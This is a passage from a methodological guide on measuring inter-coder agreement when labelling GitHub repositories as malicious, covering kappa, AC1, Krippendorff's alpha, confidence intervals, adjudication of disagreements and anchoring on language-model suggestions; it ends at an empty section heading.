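The analyst also has to decide whether coders read only the metadata or inspect the code as well. If they see only the title, description and README that the model was given, the comparison tests whether the model's labels match the ones people would assign from the same text. To test whether the labels are correct, coders also need to inspect the code and downloads.

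Coders who see only the metadata of the fake game cheat from the previous section label it benign. The model probably does too, and its answer counts as correct. Coders who open the zip archive find the password stealer, so the same answer counts as an error. A low score against coders who read the code could mean that the model reads badly or that the README lacks the necessary facts. A new prompt might fix only the first problem.

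Metadata-only coding is the right choice while a team is developing its codebook and prompt, because any disagreement is then about how to read the same text. A team that wants to count malicious repositories, or have some removed, needs coders who inspect the code.

Most teams should code the full sample from metadata alone and inspect the code for a random part of every stratum. Ideally, different people inspect the code. If the same people do both, they should submit their metadata labels first and not be able to change them, since finding a trojan will affect how they read the README.

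Inspecting code takes much longer, and the time is hard to predict. The repositories that El Yadmani and colleagues analysed had a median of 414 lines of code, but a quarter had more than about 2,300 and the largest had over 28 million. Attackers can hide malicious code in long files. One group that targeted security researchers put a malicious command in a configuration file of more than 45,000 lines.

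Code readers need written rules of their own, and a VirusTotal flag would be a poor rule. In El Yadmani and colleagues' sample, VirusTotal flagged 281 programs and web addresses, and the analyst confirmed 43 as malicious. Scanners flag many legitimate exploits and hacking tools because these do what malware does. The analyst excluded known hacking tools and looked for further evidence, such as a program that contacted a known malicious server or a web address that had delivered malware. A second analyst could apply criteria like these to test whether they give the same answers.

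Both coders and the model must also judge the same version of the repository. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a repository that began as a machine-learning project, but somebody added a link to malware six months later. If one coder had looked in the fifth month and another in the seventh, they could have disagreed without either making a mistake. The analyst should save a copy of the README, the code and any linked downloads when the model labels the repository. Waiting is risky because malicious repositories often disappear. About 90% of the repositories that He and colleagues suspected of running fake-star campaigns were already gone from GitHub when they checked.

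### Using a model as the second coder

A second human coder costs money and can be hard to find, so some researchers use a language model instead. In a study of what kinds of repositories acquire fake stars, He and colleagues had a person sort about 580 surviving repositories into nine categories, such as blockchain, databases, and spam or phishing. No second person was available, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini label the repositories using the category definitions and each repository's README. Cohen's kappa between the human's and the model's labels was 0.71, which they describe as strong agreement.

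He and colleagues then looked at the disagreements, some of which came from overlapping categories. For example, the model could label an AI toolkit as a general tool despite instructions not to. It also missed some of the better-disguised phishing repositories when their READMEs looked legitimate. They still found the model's labels useful as a check and used them to correct errors in the human's labels before reporting their results.

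The kappa of 0.71 is some evidence that the definitions are usable. A coder that had no part in writing them assigned mostly the same categories, which would be unlikely if the human had been sorting by unwritten rules. Comparing the labels could also reveal mistakes, such as a database that the human had put under web frameworks.

The kappa is weaker evidence of whether anyone can reliably recognise phishing, because it covers all nine categories. The coders could have agreed well on databases and blockchain projects while often disagreeing on phishing, and He and colleagues do not give a separate figure for phishing. The human coder also opened other files when necessary, while the model saw only the README. When o3-mini missed a phishing repository, it may have misread the README, or the README may have contained no sign of phishing. The kappa can't distinguish between these explanations.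 It also can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first, which is what a test of reproducibility is for.

The kappa measures agreement before the human's labels were corrected, and nobody independently tested the labels that He and colleagues finally reported. The comparison also could not reveal a repository that both coders misjudged from its README. He and colleagues acknowledge that they may have put some well-hidden malicious repositories in other categories, so their count of 131 spam and phishing repositories could be too low.

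In their study, the model helped a human coder. The shortcut is much riskier when the purpose is to test a model. A team might correct its reference set using one model's labels and then score that model, or a similar one, against the set. Each label changed to match the model's would raise the score, even if the model was wrong. Phishing repositories with plausible READMEs would be the worst case, because a human coder who deferred to the model would remove the labels that could expose its weakness.

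A model can still help before and after the human coding. During the pilot, its odd answers may point to overlapping categories or a missing example. After two people have submitted their final labels, the model can flag likely mistakes for them to review, as long as the team keeps the original labels, uses them to calculate agreement between the two people, and reports how many labels the team changed.

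A team with only one coder could pay a second person to label part of the sample, drawn at random from every stratum. Even 150 repositories would give a rough measure of how well two people agree, which more labels from o3-mini cannot provide. If a second coder is impossible, the first can relabel some repositories after several weeks. This tests stability but not reproducibility, and the team should say so.

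## Calculating agreement when malicious repositories are rare

After two coders have separately labelled the same sample, the analyst can count how often they agree. Suppose they label 1,000 randomly chosen repositories as either "malicious" or "benign". They agree that 30 are malicious and 930 are benign. Each coder also labels 20 repositories malicious that the other labels benign.

| | Coder B: malicious | Coder B: benign | Total |
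|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: malicious | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Coder A: benign | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The coders agree on 960 repositories, or 96%, but someone who called every repository benign without reading anything would agree with coder A on 950, or 95%.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement expected by chance, Pe. Pe is how often the coders would agree if each kept using each label at the same rate but assigned the labels at random. Each coder calls 5% of repositories malicious, so both would choose "malicious" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the sample and "benign" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Pe is the sum, 0.905.

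The real coders reached 0.96, which is 0.055 above chance. Coders who agreed on everything would have been 0.095 above it. Kappa divides the improvement the coders achieved by the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

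Now suppose half the repositories are malicious. Both coders call 480 malicious and 480 benign, and each again calls 20 malicious that the other calls benign. Raw agreement is still 96%, but Pe falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.46 / 0.5 = 0.92.

The coders disagree on 40 repositories in each collection. When malicious repositories are rare, the agreement expected by chance is 0.905, and the 40 disagreements account for 42% of the difference between that and perfect agreement. In the balanced collection, they account for 8%. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) called this pattern a paradox, and researchers have argued since then about whether it is a fault in kappa.

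### AC1 and the prevalence-adjusted kappa

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa and similar coefficients can be too low when raters agree on almost every case. In his example, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. They agree that 118 people have it and disagree about the other seven. Their raw agreement is 94%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which would mean they agreed less often than expected by chance. Gwet thinks such raters should get a high score, and he attributes the low one to the way these coefficients estimate chance agreement.

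In his alternative, AC1, Gwet assumes that coders know the right label for most items and guess only on the rest. A guess is equally likely to be either label, so two coders agree half the time when at least one of them guesses. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of items on which at least one coder guesses.

Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the coders use the two labels. If π is the average share of items they call malicious, his estimate is 4π(1 − π). This equals 1 when they use the labels equally often and approaches 0 when one label is rare. Half of it is 2π(1 − π), which replaces Pe in the formula for kappa. In the table of 1,000 repositories, π is 0.05 and chance agreement is 0.095:

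AC1 = (0.96 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.96

The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is simpler. It fixes chance agreement at 0.5 however often the coders use each label (Menzner and Leidner, 2026, *Multi-Label Agreement*). With two labels, PABAK is 2 × Po − 1, or 0.92 for this table, so it is raw agreement on a different scale.

The same labels therefore produce a kappa of 0.58, a PABAK of 0.92 and an AC1 of 0.96.

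### Agreement on the malicious label

A team looking for malicious repositories mostly needs to know how far the coders agree on that label. The two coders applied it 100 times in total, 50 times each. For 60 of those 100 labels, the other coder had also said "malicious":

agreement on "malicious" = (2 × 30) / (50 + 50) = 60 / 100 = 0.60

The same calculation for "benign" gives 1,860 / 1,900, or 0.98. If one coder calls a repository malicious, there is a 60% chance that the other does too. A reader who saw only an AC1 of 0.96 would not know about this serious weakness.

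Kappa (0.58) is close to the agreement on "malicious" (0.60) because the two have similar formulas. Let d be the share of repositories on which the coders disagree, here 0.04. If both coders label the same share π of repositories "malicious", agreement on that label is 1 − d/(2π), and kappa is 1 − d/(2π(1 − π)). The formulas differ only by the factor 1 − π, which is nearly 1 when the label is rare. Kappa then mostly measures agreement on the rare label, which is usually the one the study is about.

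In Gwet's own example, the two raters put seven people between them in the rare category and did not agree on any of them. AC1 is 0.94, but if the rare category had been "malicious", the raters would not have agreed on any malicious repository.

### Whether kappa treats skewed data unfairly

There is still something to Gwet's complaint, because kappa can differ between two pairs of coders who are equally skilled. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, derives kappa for coders who are right about a fixed share of items, whatever the true label, and whose mistakes are unrelated. If each coder is right 98% of the time, they agree on 96% of repositories in any collection. Their kappa and AC1 depend on how many of the repositories are malicious:

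| Truly malicious | Kappa | AC1 | Share of a coder's "malicious" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 98% |
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.96 | 72% |
| 2.5% | 0.53 | 0.96 | 56% |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.96 | 33% |

The coders in the bottom row have a lower kappa than those in the top row but are no less skilled. Their malicious labels are still less trustworthy, because when only 1% of repositories are malicious, a coder who wrongly flags 2% of the benign ones produces about twice as many false alarms as correct detections. Kappa falls as these labels become less trustworthy, while AC1 rises slightly.

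The assumption behind this calculation is very strong, according to the University of York notes. Real coders may miss malicious repositories much more often than they wrongly flag benign ones, so the table shows only the direction of the effect.

AC1 can also be high when the coders' labels are unrelated. If each coder had picked 50 of the 1,000 repositories at random, they would agree on about 905, giving a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.90. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives a more extreme case, in which two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items and disagree as often as those rates permit. Their kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

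Vach and Gerke trace this to the quantity 2π(1 − π). Gwet calls it chance agreement, but it is also the probability that two independent coders with the same rates will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with a different quantity than kappa does, so it cannot be a repaired version of kappa. Gwet showed that AC1 is less biased than kappa, but he measured bias against a "true" reliability defined using his own account of guessing, so Vach and Gerke find the result unsurprising. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use, with its own scale for interpreting the values.

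AC1 assumes that coders know most answers and choose at random for the rest, which seems a poor description of people reading READMEs. A coder who has seen 40 benign repositories in a row and is unsure about a vague description is more likely to write "benign" again than to choose evenly between the labels.

The choice between AC1 and kappa can matter a lot. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model and two people judge whether statements in AI-written answers were supported by a source text. On one set of 175 statements, nearly all of them supported, the model agreed with the people 93% of the time on average. AC1 was 0.926, close to the 0.948 between the two people, and Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement as very strong. Kappa was −0.010, compared with 0.615 between the two people, because the model and the people seldom picked out the same statements as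 unsupported. Kappa is therefore the better measure for anyone who wants the model to find unsupported statements.

The second study, *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026), trained a small model to pick out relevant papers for a literature review. Only 34 of 8,277 papers were relevant. The model agreed with the human screener on 86% of papers, with an AC1 of 0.843, a PABAK of 0.728 and a kappa of 0.045. It found 31 of the 34 relevant papers but also flagged more than 1,100 irrelevant ones, so fewer than 3% of its flags were correct. Yamoah and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed papers because a person will read the flagged papers anyway. The low kappa correctly shows that a flag is weak evidence that a paper is relevant, but readers need the full table to see that the model missed only three relevant papers.

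Kappa can also depend on a single item. In another of Rehman and colleagues' tests, the two people agreed on 29 of 30 statements, but kappa was exactly 0 because one of them never used the label "unsupported". If neither had used it, kappa would have been undefined. The near-zero values in *Code as a Weapon* came from similarly lopsided collections, and switching to AC1 would only have produced a higher number from the same data.

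### Two coefficients for 100 security advisories

GitHub's security advisories describe known vulnerabilities in open-source packages. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 100 advisories about software that works with language models. They used ten risk categories from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, and could assign several to one advisory. Before they discussed their differences, kappa was 0.76 and AC1 was 0.95. The paper describes these results as "substantial agreement and high reliability".

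Shifat and colleagues deserve credit for measuring agreement before reconciling the labels and for publishing both coefficients. They do not report raw agreement or a table of the coders' decisions, but a reader can roughly estimate both from the coefficients. If the coefficients came from one table of yes/no decisions, and the coders said "yes" equally often, raw agreement was about 96% and about one decision in ten was "yes". Agreement on "yes" would then have been about 0.78, much closer to the kappa than to the AC1.

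This is only a sketch, because the paper does not explain how the coefficients combine ten categories. But the final labels suggest that "yes" was rare. Of the 1,000 pairs of advisory and category, 136 are labeled "yes". "Supply Chain" applies to 44 advisories, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" applies to one, and two categories apply to none.

When coders can choose several labels, the unused ones may inflate agreement. If neither coder ever chooses a label, a calculation that treats each label as a yes/no decision counts 100 agreements for it. Menzner and Leidner point out that a team could raise raw agreement by adding irrelevant labels to the list. They recommend looking at each label separately. A reader of the advisories study might want to know whether the coders could reliably recognise "Prompt Injection", which ended up on 18 advisories, but can't tell from either 0.76 or 0.95.

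### More coders, missing labels and ordered categories

Cohen's kappa is for two coders who have each given every item one label. Other designs need other coefficients.

Scott's pi also compares two coders, but it calculates chance agreement from the average of their rates for each label. It equals Cohen's kappa when both coders have the same rates, as in the table of 1,000 repositories. If coder A had instead called all 40 disputed repositories malicious and coder B had called them all benign, Scott's pi would stay at 0.579, but Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.582, even though one coder would be consistently stricter than the other. The difference is small here, but it grows as the coders' rates move apart, so a large gap between the two coefficients is a reason to compare how often each coder uses each label.

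Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to three or more coders. It calculates the share of coder pairs that agree on each repository and averages these shares. If only two of three coders call a repository malicious, one of the three pairs agrees, so the repository scores one third. Different people can label different items, but their judgments must be independent. Yamoah and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.603 for the human screener and three runs of their model, compared with a Cohen's kappa of 0.045 for the human and one run. The three runs gave identical labels, so most of the extra agreement came from comparing the runs with each other.

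Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement, Do, with the disagreement expected by chance, De:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels, so it suits a project where a third coder labelled only half the sample. With two coders and complete labels, it is almost the same as Scott's pi, and for the table of 1,000 repositories it is also 0.58. A label is missing only if the coder never gave an answer. "Cannot tell from metadata" is an answer, so the analyst should include it in the calculation like any other label.

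All these coefficients normally treat every disagreement as equally serious. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which makes sense when the categories have an order. The labels that Tania and colleagues gave to authors run from "Benign" through "Likely Malicious" to "Malicious", so an analyst could give half credit when two coders choose neighbouring labels and none when they choose opposite ends. The draft codebook's four labels have no such order, because "cannot tell" does not lie between any two of the others.

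The analyst has to choose the weights before seeing the results. In a University of York example, a doctor and a health visitor rated the health of 366 people from poor to excellent. Ordinary kappa was 0.13. It rose to 0.23 with weights proportional to the distance between ratings, and to 0.35 with weights proportional to the squared distance. Merging categories can also raise kappa. In the same data, combining "poor" with "fair" and "good" with "excellent" raised it to 0.31. A team that plans to merge "gray area" with another label should therefore say so in advance.

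### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe a kappa value with a label from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, a kappa below zero is "poor", 0 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch made up these divisions to discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of patients in Winnipeg and 48% in New Orleans. The kappas are about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on the scale. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them only as useful benchmarks for that example. They did not test whether "substantial" agreement was enough for any particular purpose.

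Later authors have changed Landis and Koch's words. The University of York notes use "poor" instead of "slight" and "good" instead of "substantial". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applies the original words to a different coefficient, AC1. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot. The coders of the 1,000 repositories would have "moderate" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

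Content analysts more often follow Krippendorff's textbook. *Content Analysis* advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These figures have a clearer meaning than "substantial". At 0.80, the coders disagree one fifth as often as chance predicts, and at 0.667, one third as often. But no calculation shows that the limit should be one fifth rather than one quarter. Krippendorff ties the standard to how serious a wrong conclusion would be, which differs between projects.

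A fixed cut-off is also much harder to reach when one label is rare. If half of 1,000 repositories are malicious, the coders can disagree on about 100 and still reach an alpha of 0.80. If 5% are malicious, they can disagree on only about 19.

It makes more sense to judge agreement by how the team will use the labels. If it will ask GitHub to remove every repository that one coder calls malicious, a 60% chance that a second coder would agree is far too low, however the kappa is described. For a rough estimate of how common malicious repositories are, 60% might be tolerable if the two coders label similar numbers of repositories malicious. The team should set its minimum for agreement on "malicious" before the final round of coding, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever level it got.

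### Confidence intervals

Another 1,000 repositories from the same collection would give a somewhat different kappa. The University of York notes give an approximate standard error, which measures how much kappa would typically vary between samples of n items:

standard error = √[Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²)]

In the example, the standard error is √[0.96 × 0.04 / (1,000 × 0.095²)], or 0.065. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.58, from 0.45 to 0.71. Even with 1,000 repositories, the data are consistent with either "moderate" or "substantial" agreement, though they rule out 0.80. Halving the interval would take about 4,000 repositories.

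Agreement on the malicious label needs an interval too. Of the 70 repositories that at least one coder called malicious, both coders called 30 (43%) malicious. The usual interval for that proportion is 31% to 54%. Converting those limits to agreement on the label gives about 0.48 to 0.71.

Some papers report a significance test instead, which shows only that kappa is unlikely to be zero. The example passes easily, with a kappa about six times the standard error used for that test. But two people who have read the same codebook should agree more than they would by labelling at random, and passing the test doesn't show that their labels are good enough to use.

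These formulas assume a simple random sample. The stratified sample described earlier, with 200 flagged and 200 unflagged repositories, had a much higher share of malicious ones than the collection, which pushes kappa up. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies each count by its weight, 5 for the flagged stratum and 95 for the unflagged one. Suppose the coders gave these labels:

| | Both malicious | Only A malicious | Only B malicious | Both benign |
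|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sample | 70 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Unflagged sample | 1 | 1 | 1 | 197 |
| Estimate for the collection | 445 | 145 | 145 | 19,265 |

Weighting lowers kappa from 0.83 to 0.75 and agreement on "malicious" from 0.87 to 0.75. The two disagreements in the unflagged sample represent 190 of the estimated 290 disagreements in the collection, so one more or one fewer in that sample would change the weighted results noticeably.

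The simple standard error does not work for weighted counts like these, but the analyst can use a bootstrap instead. A computer draws 200 repositories at random from each stratum's sample, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculates the weighted kappa. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same method works for alpha, Fleiss' kappa and agreement on a single label. But a bootstrap can't make up for very small counts. If the coders had agreed on all 200 unflagged repositories, every repetition would show perfect agreement in that stratum, and the interval would be too narrow.

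### What to report

A paper should print the full table of labels, because readers can calculate any of these coefficients from it. It should also give raw agreement, agreement on each label, and one chance-corrected coefficient with its confidence interval. All of these figures should describe the labels as the coders first submitted them, before anyone ruled on the 40 disputed repositories. For the example, the results fit in three sentences:

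> Two coders labelled 1,000 repositories and agreed on 96%. Agreement was 0.60 on "malicious" (95% interval 0.48 to 0.71) and 0.98 on "benign". Cohen's kappa was 0.58 (0.45 to 0.71).

The team should choose its coefficient before the final round. Cohen's kappa is adequate for two coders with complete labels, but Krippendorff's alpha is better if there are more coders or some labels are missing. Menzner and Leidner recommend calculating at least one alternative coefficient to see how much the result depends on the definition of chance. This is fine if the paper names the main coefficient first, but calculating several and reporting only the highest will mislead readers.

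If the sample is stratified, the paper should print a separate table for each stratum, along with the weights. With the draft codebook, each table will have four rows and four columns. The cells off the diagonal show which labels the coders confused. If most disagreements are between "gray area" and "cannot tell", the coders probably need a clearer rule about missing information. Frequent disagreements between "malicious" and "benign" would be more serious, even if kappa were the same.

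## Settling disagreements and building a reference set

The two coders who labelled 1,000 repositories each called 5% of them malicious. They agreed that 30 were malicious and disagreed about 40. A reference set needs one label for each repository, so an adjudicator has to decide those 40. The share labelled malicious could range from 3%, if the adjudicator calls them all benign, to 7%, if the adjudicator calls them all malicious.

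The rulings also affect a model's measured precision. A model that flagged exactly the 70 repositories that at least one coder called malicious would have a precision of 43% under the most lenient rulings and 100% under the strictest.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) had the same problem with code in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*. Many researchers use BigCloneBench, a large collection of paired Java methods, to test whether software can recognise two pieces of code that do the same job. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul separately checked 406 pairs that the collection lists as matching. They agreed that 23 matched and 341 did not, and they disagreed about 42. After discussion they accepted 4 of the 42 as matches, and they estimated that 93.9% of the pairs listed as matching in the collection are mislabelled.

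They then repeated the calculation as if all 42 pairs matched, and the estimate fell to 84.4%. Most of the pairs are mislabelled either way, so their conclusion holds. The repository example is less secure, because 7% is more than twice 3%. A confidence interval would not reflect this uncertainty, since the usual formulas treat the adjudicated labels as fixed. The team should therefore publish the range as well.

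### Agreement before adjudication

The team has to calculate its reliability coefficient before adjudication, because adjudication removes the disagreements that the coefficient measures. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning by language models, follows this order. Two annotators judged 2,598 model responses, and the researchers calculated alpha for each question the annotators had answered. Another annotator then ruled on the 823 responses that had a disagreement or failed a consistency check.

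Some teams report agreement both before and after adjudication, and the second figure is easy to misread. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent 60 language models scripted conversations in which a user keeps pushing for something the model should not give, such as a false doctor's note. Parikh and two student assistants labelled how the models behaved in 50 of the transcripts, for example whether they warned the user or named the user's feelings. Alpha among the three was 0.46.

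Six language models had labelled the same transcripts. Parikh reviewed the three people's labels where they differed from the models', applied one set of written rules, and accepted 113 additional labels and ruled out 73. This raised alpha from 0.46, which the three people had reached using the codebook, to 0.79. According to Parikh, the new figure "largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings". A reader who saw only 0.79 would think the codebook almost met Krippendorff's standard of 0.80.

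Parikh accepted 113 labels, 112 of which at least three of the six models had already proposed. The adjudicated labels matched the models' majority at a kappa of 0.83, which Parikh calls partly circular. Some evidence suggests that the rulings corrected real oversights. One of the students never saw the models' labels, and Parikh's agreement with that student on "warned" rose from 0.26 to 0.80 after adjudication. But Parikh acknowledges that the reference set is still not independent of the models.

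### Ways to settle a disagreement

Discussion works best when one coder has missed something. If coder A noticed a line in a README about hiding a keylogger from its victim, coder B will probably agree after seeing it. Discussion can also show where a rule is unclear. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul disagreed about two methods that computed the same kind of digital fingerprint but handled text and errors differently. They decided that such differences were part of the implementation, not the task, and anyone can apply that decision to similar pairs.

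The usual danger in settling disagreements is that one coder gives way for the wrong reason. In *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), two political scientists annotated a text and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. On one part of the annotation scheme, they settled most disagreements in favour of the person who had used it longer. That person may well have been right, but we can't tell from the final labels whether knowledge or seniority settled the disagreements. *EVENT5Ws* (2026) builds pressure to agree into its procedure. When two of three coders agree, the third sees their answers and has to reconsider, and an expert decides only if the third still disagrees.

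Having a third coder rule on disagreements avoids this negotiation, and one person can apply the rules consistently. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist saw both annotators' answers with their evidence, and could choose either or give a new one. If one annotator had declined to answer, the haematologist checked the other's answer rather than accepting it by default. Similarly, when one coder labels a repository "malicious" and the other "cannot tell", the third coder should not automatically accept "malicious" because it is the more confident label.

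When a single adjudicator settles disagreements, nobody knows whether another would rule the same way. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested this with chatbot answers to medical questions. Pairs of medical experts ruled on 114 passages that might contain factual errors, and they agreed on 81%. But of the 24 passages that at least one expert cleared of errors, both experts cleared only two, and alpha across all the passages was 0.05.

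With three or more coders, the majority can decide, so that one eccentric coder doesn't set the label. But a two-to-one vote then looks the same as a unanimous one in the finished dataset. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant content on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the items where the crowd had been unanimous, but on only 71.8% of the rest. *Swiss4Arg* (2026) keeps such disagreements visible by publishing all twelve annotators' original labels beside the final ones. The annotators had been unanimous on fewer than a third of the passages they sorted into claims, premises and other text.

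Adjudicators can also read the code or run it on an isolated machine. This is the best way to settle a factual question, such as whether a zip archive contains a password stealer. But it is slow, and finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding malware. For example, a program that downloads its harmful part from a server will look clean if the server is offline during the test.

Finally, a team can keep the disagreement and label the repository "disputed". This is different from the draft codebook's "gray area" label, which two coders can agree on. *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of test questions for AI tutors, uses a version of the "disputed" label. When reviewers' decisions at two stages conflicted, a senior researcher removed 21 faulty questions but kept 36 ambiguous ones with a flag. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) accepts that experts sometimes have a "reasonable pluralism"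 of views, although its procedure still ends in a majority vote if they can't agree. A "disputed" label records the uncertainty, but a team can also use it as an excuse to leave a bad rule in place, and GitHub would still have to decide whether to remove the repository.

These procedures suit different kinds of disagreement, so the adjudicator should first find out why the coders differed:

| Reason for the disagreement | How to settle it |
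|---|---|
| One coder overlooked part of the README | Discussion, with the other coder pointing to the passage |
| The codebook has no rule for the case | A new rule, which the team applies to every repository |
| Neither coder knows what the software does | Inspection of the code and downloads |
| Both labels fit the codebook | Separate rulings by two or more people, or "disputed" if they also split |

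The team has to apply a new rule even to the repositories on which the coders agreed, because they may have agreed for a reason that the rule now excludes. The new rule also changes the codebook, so the team has to test agreement again on a fresh sample.

Leaving out disputed items, as Rokon and colleagues did for SourceFinder, makes the reference set too easy. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) built a reference set to test how well models extract details of human labelling from research papers. They started with 61 papers and dropped 20 because annotators could not settle how many labelling tasks a paper contained, or because it had too many difficult ones. The best model matched the reference labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other, but this was measured only on the 41 remaining papers. They then used that model to examine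 1,603 papers and found that authors often fail to report how they settled disagreements.

### Labels that nobody disputed

Adjudicators normally see only disagreements, so a mistake that both coders make enters the reference set without review. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for extracting data from historical documents, two separate teams of models and human reviewers process each entry, and matching answers become final. The method estimates the remaining error by multiplying the two teams' error rates, which is valid only if the teams err independently.

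Cecil and Freedman found that annotators can agree with each other and still miss many errors. In their medical data, the first annotators agreed on 1,339 passages and marked only six of these as containing an error. GPT-5 flagged many more, and its precision against the agreed labels alone was 2%. Cecil and Freedman then had adjudicators examine the passages that GPT-5 had flagged and those on which the annotators disagreed. Against the new reference set, the same GPT-5 output had a precision of 90%.

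The 90% probably overstates GPT-5's performance, because its flags helped decide which passages the adjudicators saw, and the adjudicators also read its comments. New runs of the same model, which had not contributed flags, scored lower. Even so, the adjudicators confirmed errors in most of the passages they saw, and many of those had raised no dispute among the first annotators.

The coders agreed that 930 of the 1,000 repositories were benign. An adjudicator should examine a random sample of these, mixed in with the 40 disputed ones. If 2% of the sample turned out to be malicious, about 19 of the 930 would be too, and the estimated malicious share of all 1,000 would be roughly 5% to 9% instead of 3% to 7%.

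### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to drift towards a suggested answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured its effect on a reference set. The researchers asked 410 crowd workers to identify themes in quotes from community conversations, and showed only some of the workers a model's suggested labels.

GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the majority labels of workers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. The second reference set exaggerated the model's performance even though human reviewers had checked every label in it. These were crowd workers doing a subjective task, so malware analysts might be harder to sway, but Schroeder and colleagues did not test specialists.

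A similar effect may have occurred in another part of the BigCloneBench study. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that used the dataset and judged whether its wrong labels could weaken each paper's claims. GPT-4o classified the papers first. One of the two reviewers saw its suggestions and supporting evidence, while the other worked without them. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer.

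| | Called the paper affected | Agreed with GPT-4o | Agreed with the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who saw the suggestions | 76.5% | 77.5% | 91.0% |
| Reviewer who did not | 69.8% | 71.5% | 96.1% |

The two reviewers agreed on 87.1% of papers, with a kappa of 0.67. In eleven cases, GPT-4o and the assisted reviewer both called a paper affected because it relied on the faulty labels. The unassisted reviewer pointed out that the software in those papers had scored badly on these labels, so it had evidently not learned them. The unassisted reviewer's answer became the final one in all eleven cases.

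This looks like anchoring, but Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul say that their design can't establish it. Only one person worked in each condition, and the assisted reviewer may have been more inclined to call papers affected. GPT-4o called 97.2% of them affected, so anyone who used that label more often would agree with it more often. The reviewers' rates of agreement with GPT-4o differed by 6 percentage points, and their rates of saying "affected" differed by almost 7. Kappa, which adjusts for these rates, was about 0.09 between GPT-4o and either reviewer. Anchoring could have made the assisted reviewer say "affected" more often, but so could a difference in temperament.

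The figures in the last column also do not prove that the unassisted reviewer was more accurate, because the same two people decided the final answers. In a better test, each reviewer would see the suggestions for a random half of the papers. The reviewers' habits could then not explain any consistent difference between the halves.

A team building a reference set should hide the source of each label from adjudicators and show the competing labels in random order. This takes little work, so the team doesn't have to wait for that experiment. Adjudicators who know that a label came from a senior analyst, or from a model with a good reputation, may defer to it. Written explanations can also reveal the source, since a model's prose is often recognisable, so each label should come only with the relevant codebook rule and a quotation from the README.

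Anchoring can persist even when the source of a label is hidden. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, workers who weren't told that suggestions came from AI followed them about as closely as workers who knew. Adjudicators should therefore record their own ruling before they see any labels. They can revise it afterwards, as long as the team saves both versions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to infer facts about speakers from text, takes this precaution by showing annotators a model's answers only after they have given their own.

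If the reference set will be used to score a particular model, the adjudicator should not see that model's labels. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul compared their labels for the 406 code pairs with GPT-4o's, then reread only the 12 pairs where the labels differed, along with GPT-4o's explanations. They changed two of their own labels, which raised their agreement with GPT-4o from 394 pairs to 396. Rereading only the disagreements could not have lowered it. They avoided the problem by keeping the estimate from before the comparison as their main result.

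### Whether human labels should take precedence

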